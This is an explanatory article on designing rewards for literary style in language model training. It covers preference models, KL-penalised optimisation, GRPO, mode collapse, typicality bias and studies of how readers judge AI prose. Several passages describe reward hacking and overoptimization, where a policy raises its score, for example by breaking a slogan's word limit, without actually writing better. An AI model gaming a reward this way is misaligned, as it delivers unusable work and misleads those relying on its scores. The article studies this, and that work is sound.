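# Reward design for stylistic and literary qualities in language model outputs

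## Rewards, preferences and what is meant by style

A language model writes by giving a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of a word), drawing one, and repeating. The probabilities depend on the model's weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts. Most of the training consists of predicting the next token in a vast body of text, which produces a model that can continue almost any document but has no consistent style of its own. Developers add the style afterwards, in a stage called post-training. Lambert (2025), in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, illustrates the difference with the unfinished line "The president of the united states in 2006 was". Llama 3.1 405B Base, which had no post-training, gave the name and then drifted into governors, gambling law and scraps of web text. Tülu 3 405B, which had post-training, answered in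 two tidy sentences. Lambert describes the part of post-training that uses people's preferences as largely about style.

Reward design for style is the attempt to steer a model's training towards a chosen way of writing, such as that of a story or a particular author. The usual method is reinforcement learning, which requires a numerical score for every text the model produces, so someone has to decide how to score a quality of prose. This is easy for sentence length but hard for beauty. A model may also raise its score without writing any better, which researchers call reward hacking.

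### What "style" covers

Style has no agreed definition. *From Theories on Styles to their Transfer in Text* (2021), a survey of research on rewriting a text in another style while keeping its content, acknowledges this about its own field. Researchers mostly rely on labels instead, as *Text Style Transfer* (2024) explains. They take a collection of texts marked formal or informal, positive or negative, and treat whatever separates the labels as the style. This assumes that style and content vary independently, which the 2021 survey questions. For example, rewriting a hostile restaurant review as a friendly one changes what it says about the restaurant. Style and content are even harder to separate in fiction, where style also includes the order of paragraphs and the way a theme develops. A request to make something "more like a story" may well change which events get told.

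When designing a reward, it helps to distinguish three things people mean when they ask for "style". A stylistic property is something a text has to some degree, whether or not anyone likes it. Examples are sentence length, imagery and narrativity, which is the degree to which a text has the properties of a narrative. Fidelity to a named style is how closely a text matches a body of other texts, such as the novels of one author. Literary quality is how good the writing is judged to be. The first two don't guarantee the third, since a page can have short sentences and sound exactly like Hemingway but still be dull.

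A script can count the words in a sentence without error. *Low-Level Linguistic Controls for Style Transfer and Content Preservation* (2019) hypothesizes that the frequencies of such simple features as personal pronouns, prepositions and punctuation marks make an excellent definition of literary style. This is plausible for fidelity, since the paper's own experiments in classifying texts by style support it. But these frequencies don't measure quality, because no one knows of a pronoun rate at which prose becomes good. Imagery can only partly be counted. A program can search for "like a", but recognising a metaphor, or telling a live one from a dead one, takes a reader or a model used in place of one.

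Narrativity is awkward in another way, because readers who apply theory's conditions for it to the same five sentences still disagree about which conditions the text meets, as the annotators did in *Retell, Reward, Repeat* (Liu, Muston and colleagues, 2026). The paper adopts an older distinction between events that can be told as a story and events that make a good story, and argues that research has focused too much on the second. It notes, for example, that suspense is a common criterion of quality even though a soothing bedtime story has none.

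*RLMR* (Liao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), a study from Tencent, illustrates the problem with using one score for both a rule and a judgement. The task is to write an advertising slogan that starts with "X" and has at most 15 words. A slogan that meets these constraints gets 8.9 from a writing-quality scorer, while one that breaks them gets 9.0. A program could check the word limit with certainty, but the 0.1-point difference is a matter of taste. A model trained on that score alone would learn to prefer the slogan that breaks the constraints, which the client cannot use.

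### How a reward changes a model

In reinforcement learning, the model being trained is called the policy. It defines a probability distribution over possible texts for a given prompt, with π(y | x) as the probability of text y given prompt x. The reward, r(x, y), is the number that training tries to increase. The policy generates some texts, a scorer assigns each one a reward, and an optimiser adjusts the weights so that high-scoring texts become more probable and low-scoring ones less so. The cycle then repeats with the slightly changed policy. The reward doesn't show what a better text would look like, so training can reinforce one only after the policy happens to generate it.

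Supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which usually comes first, trains the model to reproduce example texts token by token, with no reward. A developer needs examples of a style to teach it by SFT, whereas training with a reward requires only a way to recognise the style when it appears.

One such means starts from comparisons. People can often judge which of two answers is better more easily than they can write a good answer themselves, as Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, point out. A preference pair consists of two texts for the same prompt and a record of which one a reader or a model preferred. The Bradley-Terry formula, which comes from the statistics of paired comparisons, connects such records to scores:

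$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{e^{r(x,A)}}{e^{r(x,A)} + e^{r(x,B)}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(x,A) - r(x,B))}}$$

If A and B have equal scores, the formula predicts an even split. A one-point lead for A gives a 73% probability that the reader prefers A, and a three-point lead gives 95%. A reward model is trained on preference pairs to supply these scores. It is typically a language model with a small extra layer that outputs a single number. Training minimises the negative logarithm of the probability that the formula gives to the reader's choice. This loss is 0.13 when the reward model scores the chosen text two points above the other and 2.13 when it scores it two points below, so training adjusts the model mostly in response to pairs it ranks wrongly.

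The formula uses only the differences between scores. Adding ten points to the score of every text for a prompt leaves the predicted preferences unchanged, so a story's score of 7 is meaningful only relative to the scores of other texts for the same prompt. The strength of a reader's preference is mostly lost as well. Lambert reports that the common practice is to reduce graded judgements to "chosen" and "rejected". A slight preference then counts the same as a strong one, unless enough readers judge similar pairs for the difference to show in the proportion who choose each text.

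A generative reward model writes out its reasoning before giving a score or verdict. An AI judge is a general-purpose language model with a prompt that tells it how to score or compare texts. Lambert groups the two together, and the boundary is blurry, but they differ in practice because a developer can change what an AI judge looks for by editing its prompt, while a trained scorer has to be retrained.

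Whatever the scorer, developers rarely let the policy chase its number freely. The standard objective, in the form that Rafailov and colleagues give, is

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}\,[\,r(x,y)\,] \;-\; \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$$

Here the first term is the average reward of the texts that the policy writes. The second is the KL penalty, which grows as the policy moves away from π_ref, the model from which training started (usually the product of SFT). D_KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, is the average of log(π/π_ref) over the policy's own texts, and beta sets the weight of the penalty. Suppose a text scores 7 and has become 20 times as probable as it was at the start. The logarithm of 20 is about 3, so the text's score after the penalty is 6.7 with beta at 0.1. With beta at 1 it is 4, which is lower than the score of an unremarkable text that scores 5 and is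 as probable as it was at the start. Rafailov and colleagues give two reasons for the penalty. It keeps the policy near the kind of text on which the reward model is accurate, and it preserves variety where the policy might otherwise collapse onto a single high-scoring answer.

Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the policy directly on the preference pairs, without a separate reward model. It replaces the score in the Bradley-Terry formula with beta times log(π/π_ref). Each update makes the preferred text more probable and the rejected text less probable, and the updates are largest for pairs that the policy still ranks in the wrong order.

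### One step of GRPO

Many of the experiments on style use Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced for training on mathematics problems. GRPO scores several texts for one prompt and reinforces those above the group's average. Each text gets an advantage, which is its reward minus the group mean, divided by the group's standard deviation:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}$$

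A prompt consists of a flat note, "The Friday ferry did not run. Marta missed the wedding", and the request "make this more like a story". The policy writes four openings and a scorer rates them. The scores are invented for this example and have a mean of 5 and a standard deviation of 1.87.

| | Opening | Score | Minus mean | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | The ferry didn't run on Friday, so Marta missed the wedding. | 2 | −3 | −1.60 |
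| B | Marta had the rings in her coat pocket when the man in the kiosk pulled down the shutter. | 7 | +2 | +1.07 |
| C | The sea whispered its ancient secrets, and Marta's heart trembled on the edge of everything. | 6 | +1 | +0.53 |
| D | Marta reached the quay at noon, and there was no boat. | 5 | 0 | 0 |

The optimiser makes B more probable, C somewhat more probable and A less so. D scored exactly the average, so the reward doesn't push it either way, though many readers might prefer it to C. Every token in an opening receives that opening's advantage. The rings in the coat pocket may be why B scored 7, but "down" and "the" get the same credit, and it takes many groups to show which choices tend to go with high scores. GRPO also limits how far one batch of texts can move the policy, and it adds the KL penalty to the loss instead of the reward. Real groups are larger than four. *DeepSeekMath*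 used 64 answers to each question, and Liu and colleagues used 16 retellings of each story.

The division by the standard deviation needs closer examination when the scorer is judging prose. *OR Else* (2026) notes that the result depends on which convention is used for the standard deviation. The other common convention divides by three instead of four when averaging the squared differences. This shrinks A's advantage from −1.60 to −1.39 and the others in proportion, which is fairly harmless.

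Near-ties are more troublesome. Had the scores been 5.0, 5.0, 5.0 and 5.1, the last opening would have had an advantage of +1.73, more than B received for beating the average by two points. A tenth of a point between two openings could easily be noise, whereas in mathematics a lone success in a group may be what the policy should learn from. Lambert describes a variant, Dr. GRPO, that leaves out the division; the advantages would then be 0.075 for the near-tie and 2 for B. *OR Else* keeps the division but sets a minimum for the standard deviation. When all the scores in a group are identical, every advantage is zero and the policy learns nothing from the reward, which is one reason Liao and colleagues discard groups that score uniformly very high or very low and draw new prompts.

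### Four ways of specifying a style reward

A developer who wants real scores for the four openings has to decide what "more like a story" should mean, and there are four main ways to do this.

A theory-based measure takes its criterion from scholarship. Liu and colleagues take theirs from the literary theorist Tzvetan Todorov, for whom a narrative moves from an equilibrium through a disruption towards a new equilibrium. They score a text by how many of these stages it contains. The drab opening A does fairly well because something goes wrong and has a consequence, whereas opening C contains no event that could be called a disruption. The measure does not score imagery or rhythm, and its designers meant it to be neutral about style in that sense.

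A rubric is a written list of qualities and faults, each with a scoring rule. The developer decides what to include, and an AI judge reads and scores the text. The rubric might give up to three points for a character who wants something and up to three for concrete detail, and subtract one for every stock phrase. B would gain points for the rings. C would lose a point for its whispering sea, but only if the rubric covers stock phrases and the judge recognises this as one.

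A developer can learn a reward from preferences without defining a story. The developer collects pairs of rewrites, records which ones readers chose, and fits a reward model to the choices. The model's score predicts what those readers would choose, with all their reasons mixed together. Liao and colleagues trained their model on 200,000 pairs in which people picked the better response for its quality, its adherence to the request, its style and the experience of reading it, and style can't be separated from the rest of the score. If the annotators were partial to prose like C, the model will score such prose highly.

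The remaining approach is to compute a quantity from the text, such as average sentence length, the share of verbs in the past tense, or the distance between such counts and their usual values in published fiction. These quantities take little compute and are the same every time, but they are coarse. Openings A and D are both 11 words long, so a word count cannot be used to distinguish the summary from the scene. Computed quantities often serve as a side condition on another reward. For example, Liu and colleagues penalize any retelling more than three times as long as the original.

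These routes overlap in practice, because a developer who has chosen a criterion must still choose what will apply it. Liu and colleagues used a small AI judge, Selene-1-mini, to check for Todorov's stages during training, so the criterion came from the theory but a language model applied it, with whatever mistakes it makes. Even the "objective" half of the Tencent system, which checks word limits and formats, is a prompted language model. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, a survey by Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), treats every scorer of this kind as a compressed stand-in for what the developer wants. A model of human preferences reduces many people's reasons to one number, an AI judge substitutes its own approximation of their values, and a programmatic check is reliable only about the narrow thing it checks.

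## What theory predicts when a style is rewarded

Every scorer has small biases. An AI judge may give a flourish half a point too much on a ten-point scale, and a reward model may slightly favor the style that most of its annotators liked. Whether such small errors matter depends largely on beta, the weight of the KL penalty. The exact solution to the standard objective shows how.

### The optimum of the penalised objective

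Written out as sums over the possible texts y for a single prompt, that objective is

$$\sum_y \pi(y)\, r(y) \;-\; \beta \sum_y \pi(y) \log \frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)}$$

Since r(y) equals β log exp(r(y)/β), the two sums fold into one:

$$-\beta \sum_y \pi(y) \log \frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\, e^{r(y)/\beta}}$$

The quantity under the fraction line is almost a probability distribution, except that its values don't add up to one. Dividing it by its total, Z, fixes that and gives

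$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{1}{Z}\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\, e^{r(y)/\beta}$$

The objective now equals β log Z minus β times the KL divergence between π and π*. Z does not depend on the policy. A KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are identical. The best policy is therefore π*, the starting distribution multiplied by exp(reward/β). *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) reaches the same result by calculus.

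Z is hopeless to compute, because it runs over every text the model could write. It cancels, however, in a comparison of two texts, as GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2026), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, point out:

$$\frac{\pi^*(A)}{\pi^*(B)} = \frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(A)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(B)} \; e^{(r(A)-r(B))/\beta}$$

A difference in reward multiplies the odds between two texts, and the multiplier grows exponentially with the difference.

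### A tic worth half a point

Suppose a policy puts a stray goblin into the imagery of 2% of its texts, and those texts score 0.5 higher than the others, which are otherwise alike. With beta at 0.1, the odds of a goblin rise by a factor of exp(0.5/0.1), or about 148. They start at 2 to 98 and end at about 3 to 1, so three quarters of the texts now contain one.

| Beta | Odds multiplied by | Share of texts with the tic |
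|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.6 | 3% |
| 0.5 | 2.7 | 5% |
| 0.2 | 12 | 20% |
| 0.1 | 148 | 75% |
| 0.05 | 22,026 | 99.8% |

Half a point is a mild preference. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, it means that readers choose a text with a goblin over one without 62% of the time. Those readers may like an occasional goblin, but none of them asked for goblins in three out of four texts. The reward scores each text alone, so a goblin adds half a point no matter how many other texts contain one.

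### Readers who split 60 to 40

The same arithmetic applies when the reward model is accurate. Suppose readers choose a plain style over an ornate one 60% of the time. A reward model that fits these choices perfectly scores plain prose higher by ln(0.6/0.4) = ln(1.5), or about 0.41. If the starting model writes in each style half the time, the optimal policy at beta 0.1 favors the plain style by odds of 1.5 to the tenth power, or about 58 to 1. It writes plainly 98% of the time.

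The policy would reproduce the readers' 60/40 split only if beta were 1. With a lower beta it exaggerates the majority's taste, and with a higher beta it stays closer to the even mix it started with. *Verbalized Sampling* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) credits Xiao and colleagues (2024) with showing that KL-penalised training tends to amplify majority responses.

Readers do disagree about prose, and pooling their choices also hides the kind of disagreement. A hundred readers who each slightly prefer plain prose produce the same 0.41 as sixty who always choose it and forty who can't stand it. In the first case, no reader loses much under the 98/2 policy. In the second, the policy rarely produces the style that two in five readers prefer.

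### Mode collapse

Mode collapse is the narrowing of a model's output to a few favoured answers when many others would be just as good. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a model prompted to continue a story from the words "Without a goodbye". In all three continuations, a woman called Elara had vanished and her side of the bed was cold. The overview *Generative AI mode collapse* suggests that developers tolerate this because the tuned model's default answer usually looks better than the old one, and the sameness is visible only to someone who reads many answers together.

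GX-Chen and colleagues argue that the objective itself specifies this outcome, whatever algorithm optimises it. With a KL penalty as weak as 0.001, a reward gap of 0.01 makes the higher-scoring of two equally common texts 22,000 times as probable as the other. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* concludes from the same formula that the penalty prevents collapse, because an exponential is never zero and so every text the starting model could write keeps some probability. The mathematics is correct, but the guarantee is of little use for prose, since readers will almost never see a style that appears once in a billion texts. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives what seems a better explanation, that maximising average reward creates the pressure to collapse, while the KL penalty only opposes it and needs careful tuning.

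The formula also implies that texts with equal scores keep the same ratio of probabilities they had in the starting model. If that model writes 99 openings about the whispering sea for every one about a shuttered kiosk, and both kinds score 7, the ratio stays 99 to 1 at any value of beta. GX-Chen and colleagues propose raising the reward of good but improbable texts until they are as likely as the good texts the model already favors, which is one of several ways to reward variety.

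Rewards can't be the whole cause of the lost variety, though. Zhang and colleagues measured the variety of poems from successive versions of Tülu 3 70B, as one minus the average similarity between pairs of poems. The base model scored 45.4%, which fell to 20.8% after SFT and 10.8% after DPO. About 70% of the loss came from SFT, which involves no reward, and the formula doesn't account for it.

### Typicality bias

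Zhang and colleagues add an explanation that lies in the preference data. People tend to like what is familiar and easy to process, as psychologists have long reported, so annotators may favour the more conventional of two texts even when it is no better. The paper calls this typicality bias and models it as an extra term in the reward:

$$r(x,y) = r_{\mathrm{true}}(x,y) + \alpha \log \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x) + \epsilon(x)$$

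Here r_true is the text's real merit, and the logarithm measures how predictable the text is to the base model. Alpha is the strength of the bias, and the last term is noise that depends only on the prompt and so cancels. Substituting this reward into the formula for the optimum produces a factor of exp((α/β) log π_ref), which is π_ref raised to the power α/β. It merges with the π_ref already there:

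$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \;\propto\; \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)^{\,1+\alpha/\beta}\; e^{\,r_{\mathrm{true}}(x,y)/\beta}$$

Any positive alpha makes the exponent larger than one, which sharpens the distribution as lowering the sampling temperature does. If two openings have equal merit but one starts out three times as probable as the other, the ratio stays at 3 to 1 without the bias. With alpha and beta both at 0.1, the exponent is 2 and the ratio becomes 9 to 1. Lowering beta to 0.02 raises the exponent to 6 and the ratio to 729 to 1. The bias favors the more familiar of two equally good answers, so it does the most damage where many answers are about equally good, as is normal in fiction.

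To test for the bias, Zhang and colleagues used HelpSteer, a dataset of responses that people rated for correctness and overall helpfulness. They formed 6,874 pairs of responses to the same prompt with equal correctness ratings, and found that the more predictable response tended to get the higher helpfulness rating. They estimated alpha at 0.57 when they measured predictability with Llama 3.1 405B Base and at 0.65 with GLM 4.5 Base, each with a margin of 0.07. An alpha of 0.57 means that if one response's tokens are on average 2.7 times as probable as the other's, it is rated more helpful about 64% of the time.

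This is good evidence that raters favoured predictable responses, but weaker evidence that they were wrong to do so. Two equally correct answers can differ in clarity, and a garbled sentence is improbable as well as bad. *Is the Judge Its Twin?* (2026) cites earlier findings that the quality of generated text drops when its likelihood is very high or very low, and that raising the sampling temperature increases incoherence more than novelty. Some of the 0.57 may therefore reflect an ordinary dislike of clumsy prose. HelpSteer also consists of assistant answers, where conventional writing is often appropriate.

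A developer also can't put 0.57 directly into the exponent, because the estimate uses the average log-probability per token, whereas the derivation uses the log-probability of the whole text. For two texts of 100 tokens, the equivalent alpha is a hundredth as large, so the exponent at beta 0.1 is about 1.06 instead of 6.7. Even this small bias matters because whole texts differ enormously in probability. If one text's tokens are on average 22% more probable than the other's, the bias alone triples its relative odds. The formula for the exponent also requires the same model to measure familiarity and anchor the penalty. In practice, the anchor is usually the model after SFT, which has already lost much of its variety.

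Replacing the annotators with an AI judge may not help. *Is the Judge Its Twin?* also cites a study in which judges preferred text they found easy to predict, whoever wrote it, and this explained their apparent preference for their own writing.

### Asking for several answers and their probabilities

Zhang and colleagues propose a remedy, Verbalized Sampling, that changes only the prompt, not the reward or the weights. The prompt asks for several responses, such as five stories, with a probability for each. They reason that a collapsed model gives the most typical response to any prompt. For "tell me a joke about coffee", that is one particular joke, but for a request for a distribution, it should resemble the spread of jokes that the model learned in pretraining. As a check, they compared Claude 4 Sonnet's stated probabilities for the 50 US states with the states' frequencies in a pretraining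 corpus, and the two were close.

In creative writing the method raised automatic measures of diversity to between 1.6 and 2.1 times those of a direct request. Human raters, who judged pairs of outputs on a scale from 1 (very similar) to 4 (very dissimilar), saw a difference as well:

| | One text per request | A list of texts | A list with probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poems | 1.90 | 2.07 | 2.39 |
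| Stories | 2.74 | 2.76 | 3.06 |
| Jokes | 1.83 | 2.93 | 3.01 |

For jokes, nearly all the gain from Verbalized Sampling came from asking for a list. Asking for probabilities seems to have mattered more for poems and stories. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) tested the method on questions with many correct answers and found it no better than asking for all the answers, and sometimes worse. With up to 100 answers per question, GPT-4o covered 87% of the possibilities with Verbalized Sampling and 93% with the plain request. Those were short factual answers, so the result may not hold for stories. The method also uses more tokens, and smaller models wrote somewhat worse with it. For reward design, it is mainly useful as a diagnostic, because it shows that much of the variety that seems lost is still in the model but doesn't appear in response to an ordinary request.

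### Why quality can rise and then fall

So far the bias has been constant, and training has amplified it. A scorer can also become less accurate during training, because the policy starts to write texts unlike those the scorer learned from. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) is the classic measurement of this. Human labels were too expensive, so the researchers used a large reward model as the "gold" standard of quality. It labelled 100,000 pairs of texts, and smaller reward models learned from those labels. The researchers then optimised against a small model's score and tracked the gold model's score.

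The gold score rose and then fell, while the small model's score kept rising. Gao and colleagues fitted curves to the gold score in terms of d, the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model. For reinforcement learning, the curve is d(a − b log d). For best-of-n sampling, which picks the highest-scoring of n texts without changing the policy, it is d(a − bd). If a is 1 and b is 0.25 (invented values), the best-of-n curve peaks at d = 2, roughly the effect of picking the best of 150 texts, and returns to its starting value at d = 4. The researchers chose the form of the best-of-n curve using data up to n = 1,000, and it then predicted the results up to n = 60,000.

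Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to extrapolation. In the training pairs longer answers may always be better, so the reward model learns that length is good, and the policy then writes answers so long that this no longer holds. The same could happen with style. If the pairs show that a story with one fresh image beats a story with none, but include no story with an image in every clause, the reward model has no example from which to learn that such a story should score lower. Random error in the scorer would not by itself produce the fall. If the score is true quality plus noise with the same spread as quality, each extra point of score still brings half a point of quality on average.

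The KL penalty helped less than theory suggested it might. It made training settle earlier, but the gold score at any given distance from the starting model was the same with or without it. The researchers compared its effect to early stopping and set the penalty to zero in most of their runs, though they warned that the gold-score result might be sensitive to their settings. More preference data helped, but reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 pairs were hardly better than chance.

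Doing without a separate reward model doesn't avoid the problem. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, found the same rise and fall in methods of the DPO type, according to Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*. Aouad and colleagues themselves ask how far a given amount of preference data allows a policy to move. They model training as picking the best of many texts whose true rewards are independent draws from a normal distribution, with noisy comparisons as the only guide. The average gain then cannot exceed

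$$\sigma \sqrt{2 \min\{K,\; \log(1 + 2pM)\}}$$

where σ is the spread of true rewards, K is the KL divergence that the developer allows, M is the number of comparisons, and p is the share of texts that are relevant to a given prompt. Going from 10,000 comparisons to a million raises the data's side of the limit by only about a fifth (with p at 1). A literary dataset of 5,000 pairs supports a divergence of about 9, or under 5 if one text in a hundred is relevant, and moving the policy further gains nothing.

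In the experiments, a 70-billion-parameter reward model supplied up to 300,000 comparisons, and the square-root-of-logarithm law explained 97% to 99% of the variation. The bound explains a plateau but not a fall, which requires another cause, such as a scorer that is wrong on text unlike its training data.

Both studies use a model as the gold standard, so neither curve shows where readers' opinion of a story would peak. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their design leaves out the gap between the labels and what people want. For prose, that gap may be larger than the one they measured.

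### Where training departs from the formula

The optimum describes a policy that has finished learning, but real runs stop well before that. In groups of 16 texts, a tic that appears in 2% of texts will appear in about 28% of groups, and it can be reinforced only in those. A phrase that appears in one text in 10,000 will appear in about one group in 625. A short run may therefore leave the phrase about as rare as before, even though an extra half point of reward would multiply the odds of either one by 148 at the optimum. The formula also treats each prompt separately, but a real policy uses the same weights for all prompts, so a style rewarded in stories can spread to emails.

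A single beta is also an idealisation, because GRPO divides rewards by the group's standard deviation, which changes their weight relative to the penalty from one group to the next. If the deviation is 0.25, the half point for a goblin counts as two points, and the multiplier at beta 0.1 rises from 148 to nearly 500 million. The penalty is effectively weakest where scores are closest together, as they often are for stylistic choices. With beta at zero, as in most of Gao and colleagues' runs, the only optimum is to write the highest-scoring text every time, and the policy is restrained by the decision to stop training.

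A developer can also collect new preference pairs on the policy's latest texts and retrain the reward model, which should correct the extrapolation. Gao and colleagues calculate that retraining this way k times during a run adds an amount proportional to log k to the final gold score, under simplifying assumptions they did not test. Wang and colleagues, however, argue that when a policy and a scorer adapt to each other, they often end up with the same blind spots. Retraining is least likely to help with typicality bias, since new pairs from annotators who prefer familiar text will contain the same bias as the old ones.

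## What readers' judgements can and cannot supply

A reward learned from readers' preferences amplifies whatever influenced their choices. That may be the prose, but it may also be the author's name or the length of the text, and two readers can respond to different things in the same paragraph.

### The effect of a byline

Raymond Queneau's *Exercises in Style* (1947) tells one trivial story ninety-nine times in different styles. Haverals and Martin (2025), in *Everyone Prefers Human Writers, Including AI*, took thirty of these exercises in Barbara Wright's English translation. They had GPT-4 rewrite Queneau's plainest version in the same thirty styles, with only a short instruction for each. Then they asked 556 people, nearly all of them graduates, whether Queneau's passage or GPT-4's better matched the named style. Some participants saw no authorship labels, some saw true labels, and some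 saw the labels swapped. Thirteen language models did the same task. The table gives the share of choices that went to GPT-4's passage.

| | No labels | True labels | Swapped labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 55.3% | 47.8% | 61.5% |
| Models | 49.4% | 29.8% | 64.1% |

Swapping the labels multiplied the odds of choosing GPT-4's passage by 1.75 for people and 4.21 for models, which are differences of 0.56 and 1.44 points on the Bradley-Terry scale. The difference for people is about as large as the half-point preference for goblins that, with beta at 0.1, put a goblin in three quarters of a policy's texts.

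A reward model is usually given only the text, so it can't learn to reward a byline directly. But if the annotators saw true labels, their dislike of the AI label would train the model to penalize whatever distinguishes GPT-4's prose from Wright's, including harmless habits as well as annoying ones. A developer can avoid this by hiding authorship from the annotators, and should also keep any mention of authorship out of an AI judge's prompt.

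The models' written explanations show that a label can change how they judge the same stylistic feature. Wright's Cockney passage uses heavy phonetic spelling, while GPT-4's mostly relies on words such as "geezer". With true labels, the models chose GPT-4's version in 9 of 39 runs, and some praised Wright's spelling as a commitment to the accent. With the labels swapped, they chose GPT-4's version in 35 of 39 runs, and Claude Sonnet 4 called Wright's version "nearly incomprehensible". People's choices shifted by only 12 percentage points on the same pair.

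Labels affected the models' judgement even where there was a rule to check. One exercise forbids the letter "e", which Wright never uses and GPT-4 uses nine times. The share of models choosing GPT-4's version rose from 29% with true labels to 64% with swapped ones, while the share of people choosing it fell from 39% to 18%. Each group had only about thirty people, so the exact size of the fall means little. Still, 12 of 31 people chose the version that broke the rule when the labels were accurate. A program that counts the letter "e" would be a better reward for this exercise than either kind of judge.

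Some of the label effect among people, a 13.7-point shift, may be deference to Queneau's fame. Haverals and Martin repeated the test with the neutral labels "AI-authored" and "Human-authored", and again with a label that credited one passage to "an award-winning AI". The bias was about as large both times, but they ran these checks only on models. The study also asked about fidelity to a style, not quality. GPT-4's 55% in the unlabelled condition therefore means that readers found its passages a slightly better match for the named style, on average over the thirty styles.

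### Reader profiles and the texts behind them

Studies that compare AI and human writing often contradict each other, and Marco, Gonzalo and Fresno (2025) argue in *The Reader is the Metric* that differences between readers explain much of the conflict. They reanalysed five datasets with a total of 1,471 stories and 101 readers. For each story they computed 17 features, such as average sentence length, the similarity of neighbouring sentences, the variety of rhetorical devices and how positive the mood is. They then trained a separate random forest, a classifier that combines the votes of many decision trees, for each reader. Each classifier used the differences in these features between two stories to predict which one the reader had rated higher.

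Each classifier also gives a list of how much each feature contributed to its predictions. Marco and colleagues sorted these lists into two clusters, using an algorithm that had no information about who the readers were. Most of the lay readers fell into one cluster and most of the literary experts into the other, while creative writing students were spread across both. Sentence length, grammatical complexity, vocabulary and ease of reading mattered more in the lay cluster. In the expert cluster, the important features were the spread of themes, variation in sentence length, rhetorical variety and mood.

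The datasets differ in more than their readers, however. These are the four for which the paper reports how often readers preferred the AI text:

| Readers | Human texts | AI texts | AI preferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| 68 business students | Film synopses from public databases | A small fine-tuned model, BART-large | 57.6% |
| 10 creative writing students | Five comic stories | 12 models of varying strength | 23.0% |
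| 6 literary experts | Synopses by the novelist Patricio Pron | GPT-4 | 13.1% |
| 7 critics and writers | Stories from *The New Yorker* | GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Claude 1.3 | 2.2% |

The business students compared a model with database blurbs, while the critics compared models with *The New Yorker*. The business students might have preferred *The New Yorker* too if they had seen it. The 23% in the second row is also an average over strong and weak models, and GPT-4 on its own got higher mean scores than the human writers.

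The same problem affects the profiles. GPT-4's synopses were much more cheerful than Pron's, with an average sentiment of 0.78 against 0.05, so mood would help a classifier predict the experts' choices even if they disliked something else that went with the cheerfulness. A reward model trained on their ratings could learn to reward gloom. Some measurements are also doubtful. The paper defines its vocabulary score as a word count divided by a number of segments, which can't be negative, yet the average is −646 for the human film synopses and −239 for BART's. The claim that lay readers value a rich vocabulary depends partly on those numbers.

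### Experts and general readers on the same excerpts

Giving both groups of readers the same texts is a better test of how they differ. Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025), in *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, recruited 28 writers, nearly all from leading American MFA programmes in creative writing, and asked them to write excerpts of up to 450 words in the style of one of 50 well-known authors. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro worked from the same prompt, which contained 20 passages by the author, a description of the style and a detailed account of what should happen in the excerpt. The 28 writers and 516 college-educated general readers then compared human and AI excerpts without knowing which was which. When judging fidelity to the author's style, they also saw the author's original passage.

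In a second condition, the AI excerpts came from versions of GPT-4o fine-tuned on the complete works of individual authors. Chakrabarty and colleagues report the results as odds ratios, in which the odds of choosing the AI excerpt are divided by the odds of choosing the human one. This makes preferences look larger than they are, since an odds ratio of 8.16 corresponds to a 74% chance of choosing the AI. Converted to percentages, the shares that went to the AI excerpts are:

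| | Experts, fidelity | Experts, quality | General readers, fidelity | General readers, quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompted models | 29% | 27% | 51% | 57% |
| Fine-tuned GPT-4o | 74% | 58% | 80% | 70% |

Experts and general readers disagreed about the quality of the prompted models' writing. On the Bradley-Terry scale, experts rated it about one point below the human writing, while general readers rated it 0.3 points above. Three experts and nineteen general readers judged each of these pairs, so if a developer pooled their votes, the AI would receive about 53% of them. A reward based on those votes would mildly favour the prose that the experts clearly disliked.

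Chakrabarty and Dhillon (2026), in *Can Good Writing Be Generative?*, examined the reasons readers gave in an earlier sample of this study, with the same experts and 131 lay judges. The lay judges mostly mentioned flow, organisation and clarity, often saying one text was easier to follow. The experts wrote about narrative voice, characters' inner lives, imagery and syntax. This difference broadly fits the idea of two reader profiles and, unlike the clusters, can't be a by-product of different texts.

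General readers also disagreed with each other. Fleiss' kappa measures agreement between raters, with 0 for chance and 1 for perfect agreement. For the quality of the prompted excerpts, it was 0.41 among the experts and 0.08 among the general readers, so two general readers shown the same pair would agree about 55% of the time. The group's average preference for AI writing is statistically reliable, but it is a poor guide to which excerpt a particular reader will like. A reward model that ignores who is reading could not predict such choices well.

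Experts also penalized text that seemed machine-written, although it wasn't labelled as such. The higher the AI detector Pangram scored a prompted excerpt as likely to be machine-written, the less likely experts were to choose it, while general readers' choices were barely related to the score. Chakrabarty and colleagues say the experts later changed their minds because fine-tuning removed AI quirks such as clichés. That is plausible, but the density of clichés accounted for only 16% of the link between detection and preference, and all three stylistic features in the analysis together accounted for 25%. Most of what the experts disliked remains unidentified, so a rubric that only penalized clichés would probably miss much of it.

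### Fine-tuning without a reward

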